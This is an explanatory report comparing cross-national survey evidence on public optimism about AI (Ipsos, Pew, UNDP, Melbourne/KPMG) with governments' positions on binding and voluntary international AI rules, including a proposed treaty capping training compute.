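# Public optimism about AI across countries and governments' positions on international AI rules

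## What is being compared, and how could public mood affect a government's position?

Public optimism about artificial intelligence (AI) varies widely between countries, and so do governments' positions on international rules for the technology. People in much of Asia, Latin America and Africa tend to expect more good from AI than people in North America and Europe do. Some governments want treaties that limit what AI developers or armies may do, while others reject global rules because they believe the rules would slow development. One might expect governments to resist limits where the public is hopeful about AI and to seek them where it is worried.

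The two leading AI powers do not fit the expectation that governments with more optimistic publics will be more opposed to international AI rules. In the yearly Ipsos AI Monitor (2026), respondents in China have been far more likely than those in the United States to agree that AI products and services bring more benefits than drawbacks. Yet Chinese President Xi Jinping called for a fair system of global AI governance in July 2026 (People's Daily, *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body*, 2026). Two months later, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejects any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026).

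Two countries cannot confirm or refute a general pattern, though these two appear to show the opposite of the supposition. The comparison also pairs a question about everyday products with the term "governance", which covers anything from a ban to a training course.

### What surveys count as optimism

AI optimism is the share of a country's people who expect AI to do more good than harm, or who feel more excited than concerned about it. Each survey measures it differently, and the wording matters because people can expect AI to do good overall and still feel worried about it. For example, a translator may think that cheap machine translation will greatly benefit the world but dread that it will reduce her income.

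Many people see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products and are also nervous about them. *Public Opinion*, a chapter in a yearly review by Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI), reports that the worldwide share of respondents who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. The share who said these products made them nervous also rose, to 52%. The two shares add up to 111%, so at least 11% of respondents must have given both answers. The level of nervousness about AI in a country is therefore a poor measure of pessimism about AI there.

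Trust is a judgement about people and institutions, including whether companies will build AI carefully and whether officials will step in if they don't. *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), an international survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, asked separately whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, whether AI needs regulation, who should regulate it, and how much confidence people have in the organisations that develop and use it. The definition of AI optimism excludes trust, but trust can still affect how optimism is measured. If two people expect the same things of the technology but differ in how much they trust those in charge to be competent, the more trusting person will probably give a pollster more optimistic answers.

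### Binding rules and voluntary ones

Binding international rules are obligations that states accept under international law, usually by treaty. One example is the Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention, which is open to states outside Europe. Declarations, principles and voluntary codes create no such obligation, so a signatory can stop following them if it changes its mind. One such text is the Pax Silica declaration, a US-led declaration on supply chains for computer chips, AI and rare earths. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) reported in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that it had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026.

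Leaving a treaty is harder. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) quotes the relevant law, the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. A state may leave under the treaty's own terms, or at any time if all the parties consent. If the treaty has no exit clause, a state may not withdraw unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. A change of circumstances justifies leaving only if the parties did not foresee it, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations still to be performed.

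A binding rule can still be weakly enforced. Finke assumes that great powers in an AI treaty would face only minor material penalties for breaking it, so damage to their reputation would be the main reason to comply. Even so, treaties can limit governments' independence in ways that declarations do not. Parties to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, an unprecedented level of outside control at the time. A government's stance is its position on international AI rules, as shown by its signatures, votes and official statements. Because a treaty can constrain a government more, signing one is stronger evidence of its stance than signing a declaration, and a speech is weaker evidence than either.

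### Limits on AI and shares in it

Some international AI rules forbid or cap certain systems or uses. Others concern who gets access to the technology, the skills to use it and its benefits. A government can want one kind and refuse the other, and the word "governance" doesn't make clear which kind it means.

The World AI Cooperation Organization, whose creation Xi announced in Shanghai in July 2026, is on the sharing side. Chinese officials present it as a platform for countries to deepen cooperation on innovation, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement, Tanner and colleagues report. Agreements that establish international organisations normally bind their members, so a rule about sharing can be as binding as a ban.

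*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes an international limit on AI development. Its draft treaty aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until developers can do so safely. The central rule caps the computation used to train a model, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations by a computer). The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The ceiling is low enough that it would have ruled out the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

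Inspectors could check compliance because training the most advanced AI models takes thousands of specialised chips. Governments would locate existing chips and track new ones as they leave the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

Counting computing operations would not be enough for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP now would take 10²² in a little over four years and fall below the monitoring threshold. The treaty would therefore also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. A council, initially just the United States and China, would run the treaty. Members could use export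 controls and sanctions against violators and non-members, and as a last resort could disrupt the offending project. Scher and colleagues conceded in 2025 that the political will for such a treaty did not exist.

Such a treaty would take little away from the ordinary user. Existing models would keep running, and self-driving cars and other narrow applications would be explicitly exempt. Somebody who tells a pollster that AI products do more good than harm could consistently support the treaty, because the usual optimism question is about things people already have on their phones, while the most drastic proposals would limit systems that do not exist yet.

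Governments seem more interested in gaining a share of AI than in limiting it. Before the first session of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, the organisers gathered more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* lists both safe development and gaps in capacity between countries among the forum's subjects, along with the compatibility of national rules and the effects on society and the economy. A government can therefore participate enthusiastically without asking for any limits on AI.

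Votes also need careful interpretation. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reported that in November 2026 a UN committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, over objections from both the United States and the European Union. The draft concerned the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI. Treating the vote as a measure of support for limiting AI would group the European Union, which has its own AI Act, with an American administration that rejects global regulation altogether.

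### A scale of government stances

Four steps, from most to least willing to accept outside restraint, make the positions comparable:

1. The government seeks binding limits, meaning a treaty that forbids or caps certain AI systems or uses.
2. The government backs voluntary rules on how to build and use AI safely, such as the reporting framework of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, but does not seek a treaty with limits.
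3. The government wants global bodies that spread access and capacity, and no limits.
4. The government rejects international rules on AI.

A government can take positions on different steps for different subjects. It may want a ban on autonomous weapons (weapons that, once switched on, select and attack targets without further human action) but have no interest in restraining civilian AI. Some measures also fall between steps. For example, a treaty that requires states to protect human rights when they use AI, but does not itself ban any system, falls between binding limits and voluntary rules.

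A government that rejects global AI rules can still leave room for some cooperation, too. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that "We totally reject global governance of AI", as AFP (2026) reported. The argument for refusing is that such rules would slow development. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said in June that governments should approach AI through opportunity rather than primarily through restriction, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). Yet Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms,’* (2026) described American support that same month for joint work among like-minded nations. A government that coordinates in this way stays on the bottom step as long as it accepts no common rule.

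China is harder to place. The new organisation points to access without limits. But Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Xi also called in November for AI to remain under human control, and The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN. None of this is a demand for a treaty that would cap Chinese AI. This weakens the Chinese half of the opening contradiction, because a hopeful public is compatible with a government that wants AI to spread under global auspices. The American half remains, with a much less hopeful public and a government on the bottom step.

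### From public mood to government position

Public optimism can explain these stances only if three things are true: people who are optimistic about AI want fewer rules, people who want fewer rules at home also want fewer international ones, and governments act on what the public wants.

The first link rests on the idea that people who expect large gains from AI will see a rule that slows it down as delaying those gains. But hopeful people who trust the authorities may welcome rules that make the benefits safe to enjoy, just as people who like cars usually accept brakes and driving tests. The first link would be wrong if surveys showed that hopeful people, or hopeful countries, ask for as much regulation as worried ones.

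International rules raise questions that have little to do with AI. Treaties constrain sovereignty, and according to Nextgov, the White House objects to global standards that Russia and China could shape. A voter could share that objection and still want strict laws at home. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. On that estimate, a purely national limit would achieve little, and a voter who opposes one as futile might support a limit that binds every country. The second link would fail if people's views on domestic regulation proved to be a poor guide to their views on treaties.

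Elections give some governments a reason to follow public opinion, and even unelected governments may prefer to avoid policies that people hate. The pressure is weak, though, if few people care about the subject when they vote, or if nobody asks them about it. Finke judges public support for limiting AI development to be plausible in the United States and the United Kingdom, where polls exist, and notes that most other countries have little data. If so, the American government is refusing something that its public may well favour. This one case casts some doubt on the third link, between public opinion and government positions, but disproving it would take a finding across many countries that governments whose publics want international limits are no more likely to seek them than other governments.

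Even if all three links hold, the whole chain may be weak. Suppose each link has a correlation of 0.5, which is respectable for survey research, and public mood affects governments only through this chain. In a simple linear model the correlations multiply, so the correlation between public optimism and a government's position would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.13. A sample of a few dozen countries is too small to reliably distinguish that from chance.

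Even a strong correlation between public mood and government position would not show that one affects the other, because a confounder, a third factor, could affect both. National income is one possibility. People in poorer countries might hope for more from AI because they have more to gain, while their governments might put access to AI ahead of limits on it because they have little AI industry to restrain. Mood and position would then be correlated even if neither had influenced the other.

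## How far apart are publics, and how much of the gap is real?

Public optimism about AI can help explain governments' positions only if it differs between countries. The AI Monitor, a survey by the polling company Ipsos, suggests that it differs enormously. A survey by the Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, suggests much smaller differences, some of them in the opposite direction.

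### A wide gap in the Ipsos surveys

For the 2026 edition of its AI survey, Ipsos questioned 23,532 adults in 32 countries in March and April. In the main questions, respondents agree or disagree with statements about "products and services using artificial intelligence". In the Asia-Pacific countries, 64% agreed that such products make them excited, compared with 56% in Latin America, 39% in Europe and 29% in North America. Some pairs of countries differ even more. For example, 80% of Indians saw more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 37% of Germans.

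Hope and nervousness overlap within countries as they do worldwide. In India, 79% were excited and 63% were nervous, while only 41% of Germans were nervous. North America had the largest share of nervous people, at 65%, but the share was slightly higher in the Asia-Pacific countries (52%) than in Europe (50%).

The 2025 edition is a better match for Pew's survey because both organisations interviewed people in the first half of that year. Ipsos (2025) questioned 23,216 people in 30 countries. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reported Pew's results from 25 countries. Pew asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. The table gives the percentages for 12 of the countries that both surveys covered.

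| Country | More benefits than drawbacks (Ipsos) | Excited (Ipsos) | Nervous (Ipsos) | More excited than concerned (Poushter and colleagues) | More concerned than excited (Poushter and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 85 | 80 | 43 | 14 | 32 |
| Mexico | 70 | 65 | 54 | 13 | 35 |
| India | 67 | 65 | 65 | 16 | 19 |
| South Korea | 67 | 69 | 40 | 22 | 16 |
| Turkey | 66 | 67 | 58 | 19 | 26 |
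| South Africa | 64 | 61 | 47 | 18 | 30 |
| Brazil | 58 | 57 | 46 | 10 | 48 |
| Germany | 49 | 45 | 46 | 17 | 29 |
| Japan | 48 | 46 | 29 | 16 | 28 |
| Australia | 47 | 40 | 67 | 13 | 49 |
| Britain | 43 | 37 | 61 | 13 | 39 |
| United States | 42 | 38 | 64 | 10 | 50 |

### A narrow gap in Pew's survey

Indonesia had the most favourable public in the 2025 Ipsos survey, and 77% of Indonesians still saw more benefits than drawbacks a year later. But in Pew's survey, more than twice as many Indonesians were mainly concerned about AI as were mainly excited. Similarly, Brazilians were 16 points more likely than Americans to tell Ipsos that AI products do more good than harm, yet their answers to Pew were almost identical to the Americans'.

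The same thing happens with groups of countries. Thirteen of Pew's 25 countries are Western: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Nine belong to the Global South, a loose group of developing and emerging countries: Argentina, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Turkey. Israel, Japan and South Korea fit neither group. The median share of people who were mainly excited (the share in the middle country when each group is ranked) was 15% in the West and 16% in the Global South. The median share who were mainly concerned was 39% in the West and 31% in the Global South.

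People in the Global South were somewhat less worried than people in the West but hardly more enthusiastic. The share of people who were concerned varied more within the West, from 29% in Germany to 50% in Italy and the United States, than between the West and the Global South. Israel and South Korea, both rich, were the only countries where excited people outnumbered concerned ones.

Ipsos and Pew rank countries quite differently on enthusiasm for AI. Across the 21 countries in both surveys, the correlation between the share excited in the Ipsos survey and the share mainly excited in Pew's is 0.22. Chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about one time in three.

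### Online samples miss the people who know least about AI

Ipsos interviews people mostly through an online platform. In 15 of the 32 countries it surveyed in 2026, its respondents were more urban, educated or affluent than the general population. The 2025 edition listed 12 such countries, including Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico, South Africa and Turkey. Ipsos advised readers to treat those results as the views of the more "connected" part of the population. In Germany, Japan, the United States and most other rich countries, it considered its samples representative of adults under 75.

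Pew interviewed people by telephone in 13 countries and face to face in ten. In Australia and the United States it used panels recruited by random sampling, which gives nearly every adult a chance of selection. Farmers without an internet connection can be included in such a sample but are unlikely to be on an online panel.

Poushter and colleagues found that people who are online almost constantly are more likely than others to be mainly excited about AI. In Greece, 20% of them were mainly concerned, compared with 52% of people who go online less often. Concern also rose with age in Brazil, from 32% of people under 35 to 60% of those aged 50 and over. An online sample in a country where many people are poorly connected therefore leaves out the less enthusiastic part of the public. Online samples leave out few such people where nearly everybody is connected, so the bias widens the apparent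 gap between poor countries and rich ones.

India gives a rough idea of how much online sampling can raise the figures. In 2025 Ipsos interviewed about 1,800 of its 2,200 Indian respondents face to face, and 67% of the whole sample saw more benefits than drawbacks. In 2026 it used the online platform, and the figure was 80%. The share excited rose from 65% to 79%, while the share nervous hardly changed. Some of that may be a real change of mood, but the 13-point jump came in the year the interviews moved online, when most other countries became less favourable, so it looks more like a change in who was answering. The face-to-face sample was also limited, because it was entirely urban.

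The University of Melbourne and KPMG survey, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), shows the same problem more starkly. It covered 48,340 people in 47 countries, with at least 1,000 in each. The researchers used online panels and matched the samples to national statistics on age, gender and region, but not education. Half of all respondents had been to university. In both India and Nigeria, 92% of respondents said they intentionally used AI at least every few months.

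That cannot be true of Indians or Nigerians in general. In Pew's survey, which took place at most a few months later, 14% of Indians had heard or read a lot about AI, 32% had heard a little, 35% had heard nothing and 19% gave no answer. People cannot intentionally use a technology they have never heard of, so even if everyone else in India were a regular user, the share would be only 65%. The same calculation gives a maximum of 67% for Nigeria. The Melbourne results describe an educated, connected minority in these countries rather than the general public, though that minority may well matter politically.

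### The wording of the question

Sampling cannot be the whole explanation, because Ipsos and Pew also ask different questions. Someone who is very excited and slightly nervous can agree with both of Ipsos's statements. Pew asks people to weigh the two feelings against each other, and a median of 42% across the 25 countries chose "equally concerned and excited". A country where many people have strong mixed feelings will therefore look enthusiastic in Ipsos's results and lukewarm in Pew's.

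People do seem to feel both hopeful and worried about AI. *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* (Lau and Nugroho) describes trial interviews with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom, held to prepare questions for Gallup's 2026 World Poll, which covers more than 140 countries. Asked whether AI made them more hopeful or more worried about the future, many refused to choose. One Indian woman said she was 70% hopeful and 30% worried. Others were relaxed about their own prospects but feared for young people looking for a first job. Gallup now asks a separate yes-or-no question about each emotion instead.

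Still, mixed feelings cannot explain the whole gap in Indonesia. In the 2025 Ipsos survey, 80% of Indonesians were excited and 43% were nervous, so at least 37% were excited but did not say they were nervous. Most of these people would presumably have told Pew they were more excited than concerned, but only 14% of Pew's Indonesian respondents did. The difference in samples probably explains much of the rest. In Pew's survey, 43% of Indonesians had heard nothing at all about AI, while 91% of those in the Ipsos survey agreed that they had a good understanding of what it is.

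Small changes of wording can also matter when both surveys are online. In Brazil, 58% told Ipsos in 2025 that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks. A few months earlier, 44% of Brazilians in the Melbourne survey said that the benefits of AI outweigh its risks. "Risks" may suggest more serious problems than "drawbacks" does. In the Melbourne survey, Gillespie and colleagues also randomly assigned each respondent to questions about AI that generates text and images, AI in healthcare, AI used in hiring, or AI in general. Someone who has just read about software that screens job applicants is thinking of something quite different from a chatbot on their phone.

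### The habit of agreeing

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer puts to them, which survey researchers call acquiescence. It is stronger in some cultures than in others. Ipsos's questions are vulnerable to it because each asks whether people agree with a statement. Pew's are less vulnerable because none of the three answers amounts to saying yes.

Several results look like acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. In the 2025 Indian sample, 67% agreed with the statement about AI's benefits, 65% with the one about excitement and 65% with the one about nervousness. Japan has the opposite pattern, with low figures for both excitement and nervousness. Only 41% of Japanese respondents told Ipsos that they had a good understanding of AI, the lowest share of any country, although Pew found that the share of people who had heard a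 lot about AI was higher in Japan than in any other country it surveyed. Either modesty or a reluctance to agree could explain the low Ipsos figure.

A tendency to agree with survey statements should also show up on statements unrelated to AI. In the same survey, 67% of Indonesians but only 22% of Swedes agreed that they trust people not to discriminate. Some of that gap may be real, since Indonesians may trust one another more. Only 43% of Indonesians said that AI makes them nervous, so they don't simply agree with every statement.

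Subtracting a country's nervousness from its excitement reduces the problem. If a habit of agreeing adds ten points to each, the subtraction cancels it out. On this net measure Indonesia still leads at plus 37, followed by South Korea at plus 29. Brazil and Mexico are at plus 11. India drops to zero, about level with Germany at minus 1. The United States is at minus 26 and Canada at minus 33.

Ipsos and Pew results also agree more closely when negative answers are subtracted from positive ones. Pew's net measure is the share mainly excited minus the share mainly concerned. Across the 21 countries in both surveys, its correlation with the Ipsos net measure is 0.47, about twice the correlation for excitement alone. If the two measures were unrelated, a correlation that strong would occur by chance only about one time in thirty. The surveys evidently pick up some of the same differences between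 countries, though most of the variation remains unexplained.

### Opinions about something unfamiliar

Pew's wider samples include many people who know very little about AI. In Kenya, 49% had heard nothing about it, yet only 10% gave no answer when asked how its spread made them feel. So at least 39% of the sample said how they felt about something they had never heard of before the interview. Pew gave them a one-sentence description about machines learning human tasks, such as recognising speech or pictures. Their answers probably reflect their general attitude to new machines more than any view of AI.

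When asked whether they were excited or concerned about AI, 26% of people in India and 20% in both Nigeria and Turkey gave no answer, compared with 3% or less in most Western countries. These missing answers lower every other figure for a country. In India, 19% were mainly concerned, the lowest share in the table apart from South Korea's, but the figure rises to 26% among those who answered.

Recalculating all 22 countries this way narrows the gap in concern from eight points to six, with a median of 40% mainly concerned in the West and 34% in the Global South. It widens the gap in excitement from one point to about four, with medians of 15% in the West and 19% in the Global South. The Global South is still the more hopeful group, but the difference is now spread across both concern and excitement, and it remains far smaller than the one Ipsos found.

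Another weakness in the design is that Pew interviewed people face to face in all nine countries of the Global South and in none of the 13 Western ones. If people are more guarded or more eager to please with a stranger in their home than on the telephone, that would show up as a difference between the two groups of countries. The published figures don't allow readers to separate this effect from a real difference in opinion.

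### A telephone survey of poorer countries

For its *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* (2025), the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) interviewed people by telephone, rather than through online panels, in 19 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Respondents in Germany and the United States answered online. Samples were about 1,000 people per country, with quotas for age, gender and education. The survey included China, Pakistan and Bangladesh, which Pew's did not, and smaller places that pollsters seldom reach, such as Comoros and Fiji. The 21 countries hold about 63% of the world's population, according to UNDP.

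The results suggest that hope about AI in poorer countries extends beyond the people who use it. In countries with low or medium human development (the UN's combined measure of income, health and education), 14.4% of people had used AI for health, education or work in the previous month, according to Tech Brew's *UN report finds gaps in global AI use and attitudes* (2025). That is far below the 80% of regular users that Gillespie and colleagues found in emerging economies, even allowing for the UN's narrower question. Yet Bloomberg Law's *Developing Nations Expect AI Productivity Boost Soon, UN Finds* (2025) reports that 70% of people in the same countries expected AI to raise productivity.

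This is the best evidence that optimism in the Global South is more than a product of online samples, but it is not evidence of a large gap. The figure for all 21 countries was 64%, only six points lower, according to Gulf News' *UN report warns AI may widen gap between rich and poor*. People can also expect higher productivity without expecting AI to do more good than harm.

The Melbourne survey found a wider gap on trust. It found that 57% of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 39% in advanced economies. The survey counts Hungary, Poland, Romania and the United Arab Emirates as emerging economies, so that group does not match the Global South.

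### Opinion has shifted, but not everywhere

In 17 of the 28 countries that Ipsos surveyed in both 2025 and 2026, the share of people who think AI brings more benefits than drawbacks fell. Ipsos highlights this count, but it is weak evidence of a worldwide decline in optimism. If the share in each country were equally likely to rise or fall, it would fall in 17 or more countries about one time in six.

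Some of the changes are more likely to be real. Germany's figure fell from 49% to 37%, far more than sampling error can explain in samples of about 1,000. Indonesia's fell from 85% to 77%, which is only just outside the margin of error because its sample is about half as large. Together with India's suspect rise, these changes give no sign that publics are converging.

Surveys disagree about the longer trend. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* used the Ipsos data and found that in many countries the share of people seeing more benefits than drawbacks rose between 2022 and 2025. Gillespie and colleagues asked the same questions in 17 countries in 2022 and 2024 and found that people had become more worried and fewer thought the benefits outweighed the risks. In Brazil, the share who felt worried rose from half to 75%, and the share who thought the benefits were greater fell from 71% to 44%.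 Both surveys used online samples, so the disagreement probably comes from the questions.

The trend in American opinion is clearer. The share of adults more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in June 2025. A year later the Pew Research Center put it at 52%, with 9% more excited than concerned. The 15-point rise since 2021 is larger than the margin of error, though the latest two-point rise could be sampling error.

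### The differences that hold up

Twelve Western countries and seven in the Global South from the two groups above appear in both the Ipsos and the Pew surveys of 2025. The two surveys show similar gaps in worry between the groups but very different gaps in excitement. In the Ipsos survey, the median share of people who were nervous was about 54% in the West and 47% in the Global South. In the Pew survey, the median share who were mainly concerned was 38% in the West and 32% in the Global South, so the West was six or seven points more worried in both. The median share excited was 40% in the West and 65% in the Global South according to Ipsos, but Pew's figures for the mainly excited were 15% and 14%. Because the 25-point gap in excitement disappears under another method, it is a poor basis for a theory of foreign policy.

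The gap in worry comes largely from four English-speaking countries (Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States) rather than from the West as a whole. In Pew's survey, the median share of people mainly concerned about AI was 47% in these four countries, 35% in nine continental European countries and 31% in the Global South. In both continental Europe and the Global South, 16% were mainly excited. Nervousness in the 2025 Ipsos survey followed the same order, and YouGov also found English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europe. The difference between the English-speaking countries and continental Europe is the most dependable in the evidence, because it appears among rich countries where sampling is good and familiarity with AI is high. Italy and Greece are exceptions, with about as much concern as the United States.

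The evidence that Latin Americans are optimistic about AI is weaker. Pew found a great deal of concern in Brazil and Argentina. The 2019 World Risk Poll asked 154,195 people in 142 countries whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. According to The Next Web, 49% in Latin America and the Caribbean expected mostly harm, more than in North America (47%) or Europe (43%). Latin Americans look much more hopeful when pollsters ask about AI products than when they ask about AI in society.

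East Asia looks different under every method. Only 11% of people there expected AI to do mostly harm in 2019, and South Korea had the lowest level of concern in Pew's survey and one of the highest net scores in the Ipsos data. People in Japan are more calm than enthusiastic. Pew did not survey China, so its data can't show whether the gap between hopeful Chinese and worried Americans would disappear, as the gap between Brazilians and Americans did. But the 2019 poll found people in China particularly enthusiastic about AI, so it is likely that Chinese opinion really is more favourable than American opinion. The size of the difference is uncertain because online respondents in China may differ from the rest of the population as much as those in India do.

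## Why are people in some countries more hopeful about AI?

The divide between hopeful and worried countries is older than ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), a survey of eight countries, found that people in developing countries were more optimistic about AI's future effects. Ipsos found a similar divide in late 2021, when it asked 19,054 people in 28 countries about companies that use AI. According to the World Economic Forum's *Emerging Economies More Optimistic about Artificial Intelligence, Survey Finds* (2022), 73% of Saudis and 68% of Indians trusted such companies, compared with about a third of people in Australia, Britain, Canada, France and the United States. Experience with modern chatbots therefore can't be the main reason some countries are more hopeful than others.

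### Income and the hope of catching up

People in richer countries tend to be less hopeful about AI. The Economics Observatory, a British website where economists explain research, compared Ipsos survey results with income per person, adjusted for local prices. In every country with an income below $36,000, about the level of Malaysia or Chile, the public expected more benefits than drawbacks. The most cautious countries were rich ones such as the United States, Switzerland, the Netherlands and Norway. Ipsos's online samples probably exaggerate the pattern, but the Observatory also describes a study of 14,000 workers in 31 countries, which found that workers in more developed countries tended to be less optimistic about AI's effect on the economy.

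The study suggests three possible reasons, none of them easy to test: people in poorer countries hope to catch up, workers in richer countries know more about the risks, and AI threatens jobs that are more common in richer countries.

The most plausible explanation is that people in poorer countries hope AI will help their countries catch up. A poorer country could use AI to modernise its industries and make up for skills it lacks. Where doctors are scarce, some people may have no way to get a diagnosis except from AI. *Are we ready to meet the expectations of AI for development?* (Conceição, 2025) reports that about two-thirds of people in countries with low, medium or high human development expected to use AI in education, health and work within a year.

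In the 2026 Ipsos survey, 77% of people in China expected AI to improve their country's economy, compared with only 14% of Canadians. This difference explains little by itself, because expecting AI to make one's country richer is already a form of optimism about it. But people may be extrapolating from their own lives. Someone who has watched her city gain a metro and a new hospital in 20 years has some reason to think the next technology will help too.

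Knowing more about the risks does not seem to explain why people in richer countries worry more about AI. Stanford HAI cites a 2024 Pew survey in which 73% of American AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the American public. The experts have a professional stake in AI, but the heaviest internet users in Pew's 25-country survey were also more excited about AI than other people. Differences within a country may not match differences between countries, but neither survey suggests that knowledge makes people pessimistic about AI.

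### Fear for jobs

Generative AI automates service tasks that are more common in rich economies, so people there might have more to lose. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) found that AI optimism was lower in countries where senior professionals earned more, with a correlation of −0.44 across 37 countries, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation in optimism. Highly paid experts could lose a lot if AI makes expertise cheap. However, professional salaries rise with national income, so the correlation could be due to fear for jobs or to something else that distinguishes rich countries.

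Survey answers contradict this explanation. Gallup International, a polling association unrelated to the American company Gallup, asked 60,458 adults in 61 countries whether they worried that AI could replace their jobs. The Express Tribune's *AI job fears vary across regions* reports net scores (the share worried minus the share not worried) of +7 in low-income economies, 0 in middle-income ones and −20 in high-income ones. Sweden and Norway, where AI could presumably do much of the office work, scored −44 and −43.

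Indonesians were hopeful about AI but had a net worry score of +36, and Indians had a score of +40. In *What is Work For?* (2026), a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in four countries, Indians were optimistic about AI, but 27% named automation by AI as the greatest threat to their careers over the next decade. People in poorer countries therefore seem hopeful despite fearing for their jobs. They may fear unemployment more because they have less to fall back on, yet still think AI will be good for their country.

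Worry about AI also varies a lot between neighbouring countries. The Star's *South-East Asians are very worried about AI* (2026) reports net worry scores of +61 in the Philippines and +9 in Malaysia.

### Rich countries that don't fit

Singapore is the clearest exception to the income pattern, because it is very rich and strongly optimistic about AI. Denmark is a partial exception. In *What is Work For?*, Danes had a net score of +24 on AI's effect on the economy, and 82% were satisfied with their jobs. Gallup International also found Danes among the least worried about losing their jobs to AI. In Britain, the net score for AI's effect on jobs was −36, and only 14% expected its economic effects to benefit ordinary citizens. The Danish and British scores come from different questions, but the gap is probably too large to be explained by wording alone.

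The English-speaking countries fit the income explanation even less well, because they are more worried about AI than equally rich countries in continental Europe. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* reports that, among people in 32 countries, Americans were the most likely to think AI would make their country's economy worse. *Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (2024) also found American workers the most pessimistic about automation, and describes this as surprising given the country's history of enthusiasm for innovation.

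Pessimism about the economy may be part of the answer. *What is Work For?* describes Britain as having high levels of economic pessimism, and people who expect the economy to disappoint them will probably expect little from AI. A shared language could also matter, since Americans, Britons, Canadians and Australians read many of the same stories about AI. But English is also the main working language in Singapore, where people are hopeful about AI.

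### Political system

People in less democratic countries are more accepting of AI. Kiss and Rosa-García (2025), in *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, tested this with the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of 47 countries. They compared each country's score on the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index with its average answers to three sets of questions: how far people accept the use of AI, how trustworthy they think it is, and how willing they are to rely on it. The index scores countries from 0 to 10 using 60 indicators of elections, civil liberties, political participation, political culture and how well government functions.

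Kiss and Rosa-García used linear regression, which finds the straight line that best fits the data. The slope shows how much acceptance changes, on average, when the democracy score rises by one point. They first used the democracy score alone, then added controls, which are other differences between countries that might explain the pattern: the sex, age and education of the people surveyed, national income, and AI literacy (what people know about AI, how well they think they can use it, and whether they have had training). The table shows the slopes.

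| Controls | Acceptance | Perceived trustworthiness | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.133 | −0.173 | −0.179 |
| Demographics and income | −0.066 | −0.104 | −0.093 |
| AI literacy | −0.034 | −0.068 | −0.051 |
| All of these | −0.046 | −0.068 | −0.044 |

A rise of five points on the index would take a country from a hybrid regime or flawed democracy towards a full democracy. Without controls, such a rise goes with a drop in acceptance of about 0.67 points, on a scale from "not at all" to "completely". With all the controls, the drop is 0.23 points. For comparison, the average gap in acceptance between emerging and advanced economies is 0.51 points. The standard error of the estimate with all the controls is 0.018 per index point, so a drop of about 0.05 to 0.4 points for a five-point rise would be consistent with the data. With the same controls, the slope for trust is statistically indistinguishable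 from zero.

Kiss and Rosa-García also found that 35 to 40% of the gap between emerging and advanced economies disappears once they account for democracy. For acceptance, the gap shrinks from 0.51 to 0.34 points, a 35% reduction. The share depends on which countries count as emerging. For acceptance, it fell to 29% when they moved Hungary, Poland and Romania to the advanced group.

The calculation doesn't establish that political systems cause a third of the gap, because it leaves out income. Democracies tend to be rich, so the democracy score captures some of the effect of income. When Kiss and Rosa-García added all their controls, the acceptance gap fell to 0.07 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

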